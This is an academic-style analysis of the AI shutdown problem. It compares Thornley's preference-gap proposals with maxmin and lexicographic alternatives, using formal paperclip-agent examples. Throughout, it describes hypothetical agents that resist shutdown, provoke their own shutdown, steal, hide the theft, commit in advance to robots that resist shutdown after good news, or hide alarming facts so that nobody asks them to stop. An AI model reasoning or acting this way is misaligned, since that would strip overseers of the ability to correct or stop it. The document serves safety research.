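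An agent that preferred to be off would, for similar reasons, give up facts to cause shutdown. Thornley shows that any complete, transitive agent with even a little patience has a preference of one kind or the other, and that more patient agents will give up more. A designer could train an agent to be impatient by giving it less reward for later results. But impatience makes an agent less useful, and the plan would work only if interfering always meant giving up more than the agent would accept.

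### A general argument

The third theorem compares trajectories the agent is certain to get, but a deployed agent chooses between lotteries in which every length is possible. The first theorem covers lotteries but leaves out costs. Thornley connects the two theorems informally in a forum post, arguing that an agent with preferences between lives of different lengths "plausibly" has an incentive, in some situations, to shift probability between them.

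We can prove the "plausibly" claim if we add a continuity condition to completeness, transitivity and Better Chances. The condition is that if an agent prefers A to B, it still does when we add a small enough chance that A is replaced by something worse.

As the money-making agent example showed, a useful agent with complete, transitive preferences must strictly prefer at least one life to another of a different length. If it were indifferent between any two lives of different lengths, it would be indifferent between good and bad lives of the same length.

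Suppose the agent prefers a long life L to a short life S. By Better Chances, it prefers a 60 percent chance of L, with S otherwise, to a 40 percent chance. Now make the 60 percent option slightly worse by adding a small chance that the agent makes fewer paperclips, however long it runs. By continuity, the agent still takes this option if the added chance is small enough. But the option is now worse for the agent at either length of life, so the agent accepts this loss only to make the long life more likely. Neutrality forbids accepting a loss to shift probability between lengths. If the agent instead prefers S to L, it violates Neutrality by accepting a loss to make the short life more likely.

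This applies to every completion that satisfies Better Chances and continuity, whether or not it is cautious and whatever gaps it fills. But it doesn't establish how much the agent would give up to interfere. The amount could be tiny, in which case a designer could deter the agent by making interference require a larger sacrifice.

### The maxmin rule

The maxmin rule looks like the most promising completion because it is cautious, and fighting over a shutdown button is risky. We can test it on Allow and Resist with the same kind of utility functions as before, which count paperclips and add an offset, w, for the long trajectory. Here w takes every value from −10 to 10. The unanimity rule still leaves Allow and Resist unranked, so the maxmin rule has to rank them.

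Let p be the probability of the long trajectory. The offset adds pw to a lottery's expected utility, so the expected utility is lowest when w is −10. The maxmin rule therefore scores each lottery as its expected paperclips minus 10p. Allow scores 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and Resist scores 1.8 − 9 = −7.2, so the agent allows shutdown.

This looks like the result we wanted, but it depends on where we set the zero of each utility function. Suppose we subtract each function's value of w from the utility it gives every trajectory. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how a utility function ranks lotteries, so the unanimity rule gives the same rankings as before, and the justified preference is unchanged. But long trajectories now have no offset, and short ones have an offset of −w. The worst case is w = 10, so a lottery's score is its expected paperclips minus 10(1 − p). Allow scores 1.2 − 9 = −7.8 and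 Resist scores 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the agent resists.

(This can't happen in the model of Gilboa and colleagues. Their decision maker has only one utility function, so adding a constant to it raises every score by the same amount.)

A designer might try to treat both lengths evenly by splitting the offset, with w/2 on long trajectories and −w/2 on short ones. The penalty is then 5|2p − 1|, which is zero when p is one half and rises to 5 when either length is certain. Allow and Resist both get a penalty of 4, so the choice between them depends only on expected paperclips. Resist scores 0.6 higher, as it did for the ordinary maximizer.

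The agent that allowed shutdown isn't safe either, because it can prefer to cause shutdown. Suppose that if it leaves the button alone (Leave), it makes one paperclip at the first timestep and has a 90 percent chance of making two more at the second. Leave yields 2.8 paperclips in expectation, but the offset on long trajectories lowers its score to 2.8 − 9 = −6.2. The agent can instead give up the first paperclip to provoke people into pressing the button (Cause), which cuts its chance of reaching the second timestep to 1 percent. Cause yields only 0.02 paperclips in expectation, but scores 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08. The agent therefore chooses Cause, giving up almost all of its expected paperclips to get itself shut down.

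| | Allow (p = 0.1) | Resist (p = 0.9) | Leave (p = 0.9) | Cause (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Score with the offset on long trajectories | 0.2 | −7.2 | −6.2 | −0.08 |
| Score with the offset on short trajectories | −7.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −9.88 |
| Score with the offset split evenly | −2.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −4.88 |

With a split offset, the agent chooses Leave over Cause, but it would still give up paperclips to bring p closer to one half. For example, it might give up the first paperclip for an even chance of reaching the second timestep. It would then expect one paperclip and incur no penalty, for a score of 1. That is better than both Allow and Leave, so the agent would make this trade to raise its chance of survival from Allow's level or to lower it from Leave's.

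All three scores equal expected paperclips minus 10|p − t|, where t is 0 if the offset is on long trajectories, 1 if it is on short ones, and one half if we split it. So the agent has a target probability t for the long life, and will accept a net expected loss of up to a tenth of a paperclip for each percentage point it moves closer to that target. The justified preference doesn't determine the target, so the designer sets it, perhaps without noticing, by choosing where each utility function has its zero.

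More elaborate choices of zero wouldn't make the agent neutral. Whatever constants we add to the utility functions, the score will be the expected number of paperclips plus a term that depends only on p. Suppose we choose the constants so that this term cancels a long life's two-paperclip advantage over a short one. The agent then won't give anything up to shift probability between those two lives. But the term won't cancel a three-paperclip advantage, so the agent will give something up to make a long life with that advantage more likely.

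The wider the gaps in what the agent can justify, the more it will give up to interfere with shutdown. Thornley points out that a POST-agent's lack of preference between lives of different lengths is supposed to survive improvements of any size. Offsets between −10 and 10 can't achieve this, because every utility function in the set agrees once two lives differ by more than ten paperclips. If we widen the range to run from −1,000 to 1,000 and put the offset on long trajectories, the agent will give up about ten paperclips to lower its chance of survival by one percentage point. If the range has no limits, any lottery with some chance of a long life has no lowest expected utility, so the rule can't score it.

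If the whole offset is on one length, the same utility function is always the worst case. The maxmin agent is then an expected utility maximizer with an extreme preference for short lives or long ones, so Thornley's first theorem applies to it. If the offset is split, the theorem doesn't apply, because the agent violates Better Chances. It is indifferent between a short life and a long life with three paperclips each, but prefers a coin toss between them to either one. This agent still gives up paperclips to shift probability between short and long lives, so violating Better Chances isn't enough to make a complete preference safe.

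### Choosing a yardstick

Certainty equivalents avoid the arbitrary zeros, but the designer still has to choose a yardstick, and that choice has the same effect. If we measure in paperclips in a short life, a lottery's lowest value is its expected paperclips minus 10p, which is the score we got by putting the offset on long trajectories. If we measure in paperclips in a long life instead, we get the scores with the offset on short trajectories. Using a coin toss between a short and a long life, with the same number of paperclips in each, gives the scores with the offset split evenly. (Some of these values are negative, so we have to imagine lives in which the agent destroys paperclips.)

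In each case, the target t is the yardstick's probability of a long life, because the utility functions all assign the yardstick the same value but assign different values to anything with a different chance of survival. A cautious agent marks down options whose value varies across the functions, so it tries to make its prospects resemble the yardstick. This is ordinary caution when the choice is between sums of money and gambles, but it gives the agent a motive to interfere with the shutdown button when the yardstick is a length of life.

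A designer could let t vary between choices, setting it each time to the probability of a long life if the agent left the button alone. The agent would then choose Allow over Resist (1.2 against −6.2) and Leave over Cause (2.8 against −8.88). This escapes the general argument because the agent no longer applies a single complete preference to every choice. It gives up Option Set Independence, as Armstrong's agents do. The designer would have to specify what counts as leaving the button alone in every situation. The agent would also give up paperclips to keep its ordinary work, even when harmless, from changing the chance that someone presses the button.

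### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the most important event in a shutdown, the request. He gives the example of his dog, who has picked up something disgusting on a walk. Left to himself, the dog prefers to eat it, but when Thorstad tells him to drop it, he does. The dog's preference changes once he is asked, and Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only the preference an agent has before anyone asks.

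He therefore adds a step to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it chooses whether to manipulate the button. A request could change the agent's choice by giving it information or by giving it something new to care about.

Thorstad argues that if people think something will go badly wrong if the agent keeps running, many agents would take this as a credible warning and come to prefer shutdown. He connects the idea to research by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on robots that try to satisfy human preferences but must learn them from people's behavior. Benavoli and colleagues prove related results for a robot whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences. The robot always remains under the person's supervision if the person is rational, but if the person makes mistakes, it remains under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they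 want.

This part of the objection is consistent with all of the theorem's conditions. Thornley's agent acts on its current beliefs, which can include what it has learned from a request. If the request makes it prefer P to U, the theorem implies that it will choose Cause. Thorstad would be content with that in an emergency, and it's hard to disagree.

But the information helps only if the agent cares about what the person is warning it about. The agent that cares only about paperclips might learn something relevant from a request, such as that its factory is about to explode. More often, it will learn only that people dislike what it is doing and are likely to press the button, which can make resisting more attractive. Suppose that staying on is worth two extra paperclips and that choosing Prevent holds the chance of a press to 5 percent. If the chance would otherwise be 10 percent, Prevent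 gains the agent an expected 0.1 paperclips. If a request raises that chance to 90 percent, the expected gain is 1.7. In the original example of Allow and Resist, the agent already recognizes that people want to shut it down, and the ordinary maximizer resists anyway.

Thorstad acknowledges this reply but says it needs a further assumption, that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them even when people state them emphatically. He says Thornley's arguments don't establish this. In his view, it may be hard to build an agent that always does what we want, but an agent that sometimes doesn't wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe after we had begged it to stop.

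This seems right as a point about how likely catastrophe is, but it does less to defend complete preferences in the role Thornley has in mind. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defense, in case people fail both to align an agent with human wishes and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. If an agent listens to requests because it cares about the people making them, the first line of defense has worked. The question of whether gaps in the justified preference are enough is about an agent that may not care about those people.

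Thorstad also argues that an agent may value compliance itself. It might not care about manipulating the button when nobody has asked it to shut down, but strongly prefer not to do so after a request. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so Thornley's proof doesn't apply to it. Thornley worries that an agent's aversion to manipulating the button might not be strong enough. The agent could leave the button alone throughout training, then manipulate it when it found an opportunity far better than any it had met before. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train in this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise inclined to ignore people.

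Benavoli and colleagues give a more formal version of a preference that changes with the request. They first suppose that utility is the sum of two independent terms, one for the task and one for shutdown. Like Thornley, they conclude that such an agent can't be both useful and shutdownable. They then let the preference for shutdown depend on what the person says, so that the agent prefers to shut down when told to shut down and to stay on when told to stay on. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth similarly describes the aim as an agent that follows one goal until someone presses the button and another afterward.

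The lexicographic utilities that Benavoli and colleagues propose violate continuity, because they put obedience above any amount of success at the task. This blocks the last step of the general argument in situations where obedience is at stake. Such an agent would give up any number of paperclips rather than raise its chance of disobeying, so nobody could tempt it to ignore an instruction it had already received.

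But the priority applies only to instructions that somebody has given, and the agent can act before then. The agent is perfectly obedient both in a future where people tell it to shut down and it does, and in one where nobody ever tells it to, so it chooses between these futures using its other preferences. If those are complete and count paperclips, it prefers the future without the instruction and will give up some paperclips to make that future more likely. It could do this by hiding what would alarm people, or by keeping them too busy to look. The designers could count these actions as disobedience too, but they would then need a definition that covered every way of influencing whether people ask. The problem doesn't arise in Thorstad's model, because people there decide whether to make a request before the agent does anything.

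## The view that a complete preference is safe if it ignores the probability of shutdown

The general argument against complete preferences begins with an agent that prefers some long life to some short one, or the reverse. But a deployed agent may never need such a preference. It chooses between lotteries in which every length of life is possible, and it could rank all of those lotteries without ranking any long life against any short one.

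In his 2025 paper, Thornley argues that an agent would be both useful and safe to switch off if it had preference gaps when lengths of life are known, and a complete preference over the choices it will actually face. He says the complete preference is safe because it ignores how probable each length of life is.

### From trajectories to lotteries

Thornley first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. He thinks designers could directly train agents to meet this condition, but he also derives it from POST and three other conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.

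When two lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common, POST implies that the agent doesn't prefer any trajectory in one to any trajectory in the other. Negative Dominance, the axiom that Lederman defends, then implies that the agent can't prefer either lottery to the other.

Lotteries that share some lengths but not all are harder. Suppose that there are three equally likely states of the world, and that the money-making agent has six options:

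| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short life | $3, short life | $3, short life |
| B | $2, short life | $2, short life | $5, long life |
| C | $1, short life | $4, long life | $4, long life |
| D | $3, long life | $3, long life | $3, long life |
| E | $5, short life | $2, long life | $2, long life |
| F | $4, short life | $4, short life | $1, long life |

The agent prefers A's trajectory to B's in the first two states and has a preference gap in the third. If that were enough for it to prefer A to B, then by the same reasoning it would prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. These preferences would form a cycle, which the second condition (Acyclicity) forbids.

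The third condition, Non-Arbitrariness, prevents the agent from avoiding the circle by dropping just one of these preferences. If the agent has any preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it must prefer one option to another whenever it prefers the first option's trajectory in nearly all states and disprefers it in none. Even if "nearly all" means more than two states in three, a longer table produces a new circle. So the agent has no preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths.

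Non-Arbitrariness is the most doubtful of the three. An agent that lacked only the preference for F over A would be odd, but not obviously incompetent. This doubt doesn't affect Thornley's argument that the agent won't give anything up to change its length of life, because that argument uses only lotteries with no lengths in common.

### Paying to shift probability

That argument also requires that an agent with no preference between several things prefers not to give something up to shift probability between them. Thornley illustrates this condition with a shop that is giving away ice cream, where a spin of a wheel decides the flavor. You have no preference between any of the flavors on the wheel, and the server offers to make a flavor of your choice more likely for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would reliably turn him down, whether your lack of preference comes from indifference or from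 preference gaps.

He gives two other reasons to expect this of competent agents. Suppose that on Mondays you can pick a flavor or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays you must spin but can bribe the server to change the odds. Someone who is happy to spin on Monday but offers a bribe on Tuesday is behaving very strangely. Training should also discourage such bribes, because an agent fetching coffee wastes its user's money if it pays the barista to make one of two identical cups more likely.

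We can now derive Neutrality, which applies to any two same-length lotteries, X and Y. If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y given each possible length, and prefers X given at least one of them, it reliably chooses X.

Allow has a short part, which is what happens if the agent's life is short, and a long part, which is what happens if it is long. These parts have no lengths in common, so the agent has no preference between them. In Resist, both parts are worse and their probabilities are different. Choosing Resist would therefore mean accepting a loss to shift probability between two parts the agent doesn't rank. A competent agent won't do that, so it chooses Allow. The same reasoning applies to any pair of lotteries that meets the definition.

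Ignoring the probability of shutdown may look like a familiar mistake. Thornley considers a case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks you for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you will wish you hadn't paid. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. But that is a reason to pay only because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. The neutral agent has no matching preference for a longer life with two paperclips over a shorter life with one.

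### When resisting costs something

Neutrality covers choices between two options, but real agents have many, so Thornley adds a condition called Maximality. Under Maximality, the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the remaining options. Suppose that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is some way of allowing it that is at least as good given each length and better given at least one. Neutrality then implies that the agent prefers allowing shutdown, and Maximality implies that it never resists. The same argument shows that the agent never seeks shutdown if, for every way of seeking it, some way of not seeking it is at least as good given each length and better given at least one.

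Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown almost always requires the agent to give something up, because it takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. In one of several exceptions he discusses, a paperclip-making agent builds a factory in the most convenient spot, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. The agent isn't giving anything up to block the button, so Neutrality doesn't require it to build elsewhere. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. That should work for one badly placed factory, but it may work less well for an agent that does better the more computers it controls, since taking over computers could also take away people's means of stopping it.

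An agent might also build other agents to help it, and those could resist shutdown. In an online reply, Thornley concedes that POST alone does not rule this out, because a POST-agent would create other agents if doing so looked good enough given each possible trajectory length. He points out that the easiest way to create them is to make exact copies, which would be neutral too. An agent that wanted helpers with different preferences would probably have to train them, and would face its own alignment problem.

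In the most troublesome exception, surviving a fight would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose that an option called Resist* has the same probabilities as Resist, but this evidence leads the agent to expect ten paperclips at the second timestep instead of two. Resist* is worse than Allow if the life is short, since the agent makes no paperclips instead of one, but better if the life is long, since it makes ten instead of three, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

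Thornley has several replies:

- Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that people are willing to let the agent work.
- Surviving after a feeble effort to resist is better evidence of power than surviving after a strong one. If a feeble effort gives the agent eleven paperclips in a long life instead of ten, Neutrality makes it prefer the feeble effort. In his example, that raises its chance of reaching the second timestep from 10 percent to only 10.01 percent.
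- The evidence matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own abilities, but the cost of resisting remains.
- People can add to that cost, for example by refusing to trade with agents that resist.

These replies make dangerous cases look less common, but they depend on what the agent believes about itself and about people.

### Adding up across lengths

Neutrality also does not settle many ordinary choices that a useful agent has to make. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent chooses between Exploit, which adds $1 to the user's bank account now and nothing later, and Invest, which adds nothing now and $3 later. Either way, there is a 99 percent chance that the agent will still be running when the later payment is due. Exploit is better if the agent shuts down before then, and Invest is better otherwise.

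To settle such choices, Thornley assumes that the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer when it compares lotteries over lives of one length. This gives a separate utility function for each length. We then need an exchange rate between them, which he gets from a method that Frank Ramsey used in the 1920s. Consider two coin tosses, each between a short life and a long one:

- *Early*: the user gains $1 if the life is short and nothing if it is long.
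- *Late*: the user gains nothing if the life is short and $1 if it is long.

If the agent is indifferent between these tosses, a dollar in a short life counts as much as a dollar in a long one. The designer sets the exchange rate by choosing which tosses to make the agent indifferent between. Training the agent to pick between them at random isn't enough, because a preference gap could also make it do that. The designer also has to train it to take any improved version of either toss over the other toss, such as a version that pays $2 in Early.

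With the utilities on one scale, Thornley proves Neutrality+. For each option, take the expected utility given each possible length, and add these up. The agent reliably chooses whichever option has the higher total:

- An ordinary maximizer ranks X by the sum of p(l) × u(X given l) over all lengths l, where p(l) is the probability of length l if the agent chooses X.
- A neutral+ agent ranks X by the sum of u(X given l), without the probabilities.

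The proof needs Transitivity and a weak form of Independence, under which swapping one part of a lottery for an equally good part makes no difference if the swap doesn't change the probabilities of the lengths. To illustrate the proof, we can write Exploit and Invest as pairs, with utility in a short life first and utility in a long life second. Exploit is (1, 1) and Invest is (0, 3).

1. Compare Invest with an even chance of a short life worth 0 and a long life worth 2.5. Invest is no worse in a short life and better in a long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it.
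2. Move 1.2 units of utility from the long life to the short one, which gives (1.2, 1.3). By the exchange rate, the agent is indifferent between this lottery and the last one.
3. The new lottery is better than Exploit at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Exploit.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

Neutral+ agents act as though they were certain that they couldn't affect how long they will run. They don't need to believe this, which is an advantage over schemes that rely on convincing an agent of something false. The exchange rates also determine the probability of each length that the agent acts on. If a dollar in a short life counts for half as much as a dollar in a long one, the agent plans as though short lives were half as likely. Weighting lengths this way also lets designers deal with infinitely many possible lengths, where an unweighted sum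 might have no finite value. Thornley contrasts his agents with Armstrong's, which behave as though they were certain never to shut down and so will make long-term investments even when shutdown is imminent.

### Complete in deployment

Under Neutrality+, an agent ranks every pair of same-length lotteries. When two have equal totals, the agent is indifferent between them and has no preference gap, because any improvement to either breaks the tie. If Thornley is right that competent agents only face same-length lotteries, a neutral+ agent has complete preferences over everything it can choose in deployment.

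He says that the agent's gaps then play "a vital but indirect role." The gaps matter during training, when designers can set up simple environments with known lengths. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents in small gridworlds to choose at random between lengths. They hope that gaps learned this way will lead an agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths when it later faces true lotteries.

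This answers part of the question about complete preferences. The general argument doesn't apply to a neutral+ agent, because the agent has no preference between a sure long life and a sure short one. But someone who watched only its deployed choices would see a complete ranking. A designer who could install that ranking directly would get the same choices without giving the agent preference gaps.

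### Three ways to complete the ranking

Neutrality+ isn't the only complete ranking that ignores the probabilities. We can find others with the two-preference model of Gilboa and colleagues if we treat the length of the agent's life as the state of the world. Each option is then an act that gives some utility at each length. Suppose that every probability function over lengths is admissible, and that we apply the same functions to every option. The unanimity rule then ranks one option at least as high as another if and only if it is at least as good at each length, which is the comparison Neutrality depends on.

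The agent knows that its actions affect how long it will run, so these aren't its real beliefs. They are a device for making its ranking ignore what it knows. A completion now has to rank options when one is better in a short life and the other in a long one. We can compare three rules:

- *Sum*: add the two utilities, as in Neutrality+.
- *Minimum*: take the lower utility, as the maxmin rule does.
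- *Minimum with tie-breaks*: take the lower utility, and if two options tie, compare their higher utilities.

| Choice | Sum | Minimum | Minimum with tie-breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (1, 3) or Resist (0, 2) | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Allow (1, 3) or Resist at a late cost (1, 2) | Allow | Tie | Allow |
| Exploit (1, 1) or Invest (0, 3) | Invest | Exploit | Exploit |
| Allow (1, 3) or Resist* (0, 10) | Resist* | Allow | Allow |
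| Allow (1, 3) or Resist with a quick gain (1.5, 2) | Allow | Resist | Resist |

All three rules favor Allow in the original example, where resisting means one fewer paperclip at either length. In the second row, the agent resists by using up wire that it wouldn't have needed until the second timestep, so resisting lowers the paperclip count only if the agent lasts that long. Allow and Resist now have the same minimum, so the plain minimum rule ranks them equally, and by Maximality the agent sometimes resists. The justified preference is strictly for Allow, but a completion can still rank the two equally because it has to preserve only weak rankings.

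If people might shut the agent down before it has made anything, every option has a worst case of zero paperclips. The plain minimum rule then ranks all options equally, and the agent chooses at random between working, doing nothing and resisting. Tie-breaks solve this problem because they ensure that improving an option at any length, without making it worse at another, always improves its rank. The sum also has this property. Any rule with this property satisfies Neutrality, provided that it depends only on an option's utility given each length.

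The third row shows the drawback of caution. Under both minimum rules, a dollar now ranks above $3 later, and it would still rank higher if the later payment were a million dollars. This is because both rules rank an option by how it does in the life where it does worst, which for an investment is a short life.

A designer could change this by adding a constant to every short life's utility. With 5 added, Exploit becomes (6, 1) and Invest becomes (5, 3), so both minimum rules favor Invest. The ranking by sum doesn't change, because both totals rise by 5. When the maxmin rule filled gaps in taste, shifting the zeros of the utility functions changed which length of life the agent would give something up to reach. Here, the zeros affect only which length the agent tries hardest to do well in, because the calculation doesn't use the probabilities of the lengths.

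In the last two rows, Neutrality doesn't apply, and under every rule the agent resists in one of them. The sum is 10 for Resist* and 4 for Allow, so a neutral+ agent with this exchange rate reliably resists shutdown. In the final row, resisting means moving to a hidden workshop that has half a paperclip's worth of spare wire but is a worse place to work later. An agent that follows the minimum rules moves because this improves the worst case.

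Any exchange rate that makes a neutral+ agent invest also makes it choose Resist*. Suppose that utility in a short life has weight w and utility in a long life has weight 1 − w. Invest gives up one unit in a short life for two in a long one, so the agent chooses it over Exploit if w is below two thirds. Resist* gives up one unit for seven, so the agent chooses it over Allow if w is below seven eighths. A rule based only on these numbers can't separate a good investment from a dangerous fight. Thornley's case for safety therefore depends heavily on his claim that options like Resist* will be rare or feeble.

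### Independence and Better Chances

Ignoring the probabilities of different lengths has some strange consequences for how an agent treats mixtures of options. In one of Thornley's examples, the agent can choose between two lotteries:

- X is an 80 percent chance of a short life worth 1 and a 20 percent chance of a long life worth 6.
- Y is a 20 percent chance of a short life worth 1 and an 80 percent chance of a long life worth 5.

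A neutral agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, because X is as good as Y in a short life and better in a long one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its chosen lottery or a long life worth only 1. If it chose X, a long life is worth about 1.8 on average, because most long lives come from the toss that gives a value of 1. If it chose Y, a long life is worth about 2.8 on average. The agent now prefers Y, which violates Independence.

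In similar cases, a neutral+ agent violates Better Chances even though all the options are same-length lotteries. Say the first option gives a 10 percent chance of a short life worth 5 and a 90 percent chance of a long life worth 0. The second gives a 90 percent chance of a short life worth 0 and a 10 percent chance of a long life worth 4. The agent prefers the first option because its values total 5 rather than 4. But if a coin toss decides between the options, nine out of ten short lives come from the second and nine out of ten long lives come from the first. A short life is then worth 0.5 on average and a long life 0.4, for a total of 0.9, which is less than the second option's 4. So the agent would rather have the second option for certain than an even chance of replacing it with the one it prefers.

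This is awkward for Thornley, who defends Better Chances in his 2024 paper, because a neutral+ agent violates the condition among the lotteries he expects it to face in deployment. The agent satisfies the condition when it compares two trajectories, or two lotteries with no lengths in common, which are the comparisons that matter in his first theorem.

An agent that violates Independence may also be open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Thornley accepts that this could give the agent a reason to change its own preferences, and that the new preferences might favor resisting shutdown. He replies that changing them would be difficult and take resources, and that a neutral agent would do it in the way that used the fewest resources, so people would probably notice.

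The rule has more problems if we extend it to all lotteries. Suppose an agent ranks every lottery by its average utility across the possible lengths, still ignoring how probable they are. If a sure short life is worth 1 and a sure long life is worth 3, the agent prefers the long life. But any lottery between them scores 2, so the agent doesn't care whether the chance of the long life is 40 or 60 percent. This violates Better Chances even for trajectories.

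The extended rule also violates continuity. The agent prefers a sure long life worth 3 to a sure long life worth 2.5. But if the better life has a one-in-a-million chance of turning out to be the short one, its score falls from 3 to 2, and the agent prefers the life worth 2.5.

An agent like this has a new reason to interfere with the button. It won't sacrifice any paperclips to make a short life less likely, but it will sacrifice up to one to make a short life impossible. (If it used the sum instead of the average, it would sacrifice paperclips to keep both lengths possible.) Thornley would answer that a competent agent never treats any length as impossible, so it would never believe that an action could make one impossible.

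His own agent has gaps in these cases and doesn't reliably give something up to rule out a short life, but by Maximality it would still choose at random between ruling one out and leaving it possible. In both versions, the protection comes from the agent's beliefs, so an agent that rounded very small probabilities down to zero could lose it.

### Recklessness and lost performance

Some drawbacks of Neutrality affect ordinary work. Thornley gives the example of an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance and can work or steal. Working earns $1 now and leaves a 99 percent chance of earning another $100 later. Stealing brings in $2 now, but people will probably find out, which leaves only a 1 percent chance of the $100.

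Stealing is better by a dollar whether the agent's life is short or long, so a neutral agent reliably steals. This is true of every completion that satisfies Neutrality. The user can expect $100 if the agent works and $3 if it steals. The agent steals because it won't give up a dollar to keep running, which is also why it doesn't resist shutdown.

Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things that people dislike, but this agent at least lets people shut it down afterwards. They can then retrain it to care about not stealing, so that stealing is worth nothing at the first timestep and the agent prefers to work. He concludes that designers need to get only POST right on the first attempt, and can correct the agent's other preferences later.

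This is an advantage over an agent that won't allow correction, but only if people can still correct the agent after its first mistake. They could if it stole $2, but some things a highly capable agent could do in a single timestep might leave them unable to.

Thorstad argues that POST-agents have a high "safety tax", meaning that they lose too much performance for the safety they gain. He compares them to someone who reasons that they'll be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. In his main example, an agent collects coins in a small gridworld and can press a button that extends its life from two timesteps to five. A neutral agent chooses at random between the two lengths, even if the longer life offers far more coins. The gridworld's designer can add any number of coins, so the loss has no limit. Thorstad notes that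 Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem, since their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a life of the same length.

Thornley's reply to the windshield case works here as a defense of the agent's reasoning, since the agent has no preference for the longer life. But the user may well prefer it, and Thorstad is concerned with what the user loses. A defender could say that his gridworld doesn't represent choices in deployment because its lengths are known, but the stealing example does represent them, and its losses are unlimited too. Even if the agent would go on to earn a million dollars instead of $100, it would risk all of it for one extra dollar.

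How much this matters depends on who should control how long the agent runs. If people decide when to switch the agent off and its behavior has little effect on their decision, Neutrality has almost no drawback. The drawback is serious when the agent can easily provoke a shutdown that its user doesn't want. Designers can reduce this drawback by training the agent to care about whatever would provoke people, but they have to anticipate what those things are.

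A neutral agent can still avoid some kinds of harm to itself. Thornley describes a trash-collecting robot that can cross a busy road now, with a 50 percent chance that a car will destroy it, or wait for a gap in the traffic. He defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a car accident doesn't shorten the robot's trajectory, but the robot gets nothing done for the rest of it. Crossing now has an expected utility of 2 and waiting has an expected utility of 3, so the robot waits.

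A drawback of this definition is that cutting an agent's power without sending the signal counts as an accident, so a neutral agent may use resources to prevent it. The agent may also try to prevent people from taking back money it stole while leaving it running, so it would have a reason to hide the theft from them.

### Managing the news

Another problem arises when an agent can make plans that depend on news it hasn't received yet. Soares and colleagues described it in 2015, and Thornley adapts their case. An agent has earned nothing so far and will earn $1 at each of the next two timesteps. During the first, it will learn whether its third timestep would be worth nothing or $3, which are equally likely. If the third timestep would be worth nothing, people will let the agent run through it. If it would be worth $3, there is an 80 percent chance that they will shut the agent down before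 then.

The agent can build a robot now that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the news is good. The robot cuts the chance of an early shutdown after good news from 80 percent to 20 percent. A short life is worth $2 with or without the robot. With it, more of the long lives follow good news, so the average value of a long life rises from $2.50 to about $3.33. If the robot costs nothing, a neutral agent builds it.

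The agent is changing which long lives are likely so that a larger share of them are good, rather than giving something up to live longer. It could also do the reverse and commit to shutting down after bad news, which would remove some of the bad long lives from the average.

Thornley offers several reasons not to worry much:

- The agent has to commit itself in advance. Once it has heard the news, resisting shutdown costs something at each length and gains nothing, so it won't resist.
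- Commitments usually cost something. If the robot costs $1, its total is about 3.3 against 4.5 for leaving things alone, so a neutral+ agent doesn't build it. (The agent would pay up to about 42 cents.)
- The agent will make its commitment in the cheapest way, even if that makes immediate shutdown far more likely. It won't pay extra for secrecy, so people will probably notice.
- If a cheap way happens to be secret, the agent will probably commit itself to shutting down at once after all but the very best news, and gain little from also resisting after that.

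The second reply depends on the size of the cost, which people can influence. Thornley calls the commitment in the fourth reply "fairly benign", and an agent with this commitment is better than one that resists shutdown. But the commitment would make the agent nearly useless, and solving the shutdown problem requires an agent that doesn't cause its own shutdown.

The minimum rules do somewhat better in this example. A short life is the worst case, and the robot doesn't improve it, so any cost deters the agent under either rule. Under the plain rule, the agent is again indifferent if the robot is free.

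### Putting obedience first

Lexicographic utilities are another kind of complete ranking that violates continuity. Benavoli and colleagues model each option as a pair consisting of whether the robot shuts down and what it does about its task. The robot chooses after a person tells it to shut down or to stay on.

Benavoli and colleagues first try adding a fixed bonus for obedience. The paperclip agent expects to gain 0.6 paperclips by evading shutdown, so a bonus of 1 is enough to make it obey. If evading shutdown lets it complete two such tasks, it expects to gain 1.2, and the bonus is too small. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, which has no clear limit. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because every obedient option would then have infinite utility and the agent couldn't tell good work from bad.

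A lexicographic ranking avoids both problems. It ranks options by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties. This ranks every pair of options in the paper's model, and the robot always follows the instruction. So it is a second example of a safe complete preference, at least when the robot makes a single choice after an instruction and the results are certain. The paper doesn't model time, and it leaves open how to build such a robot.

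Uncertainty makes the ranking much harder to use. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, since any drive could end in a fatal accident. They think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as a pilot can take over from an autopilot.

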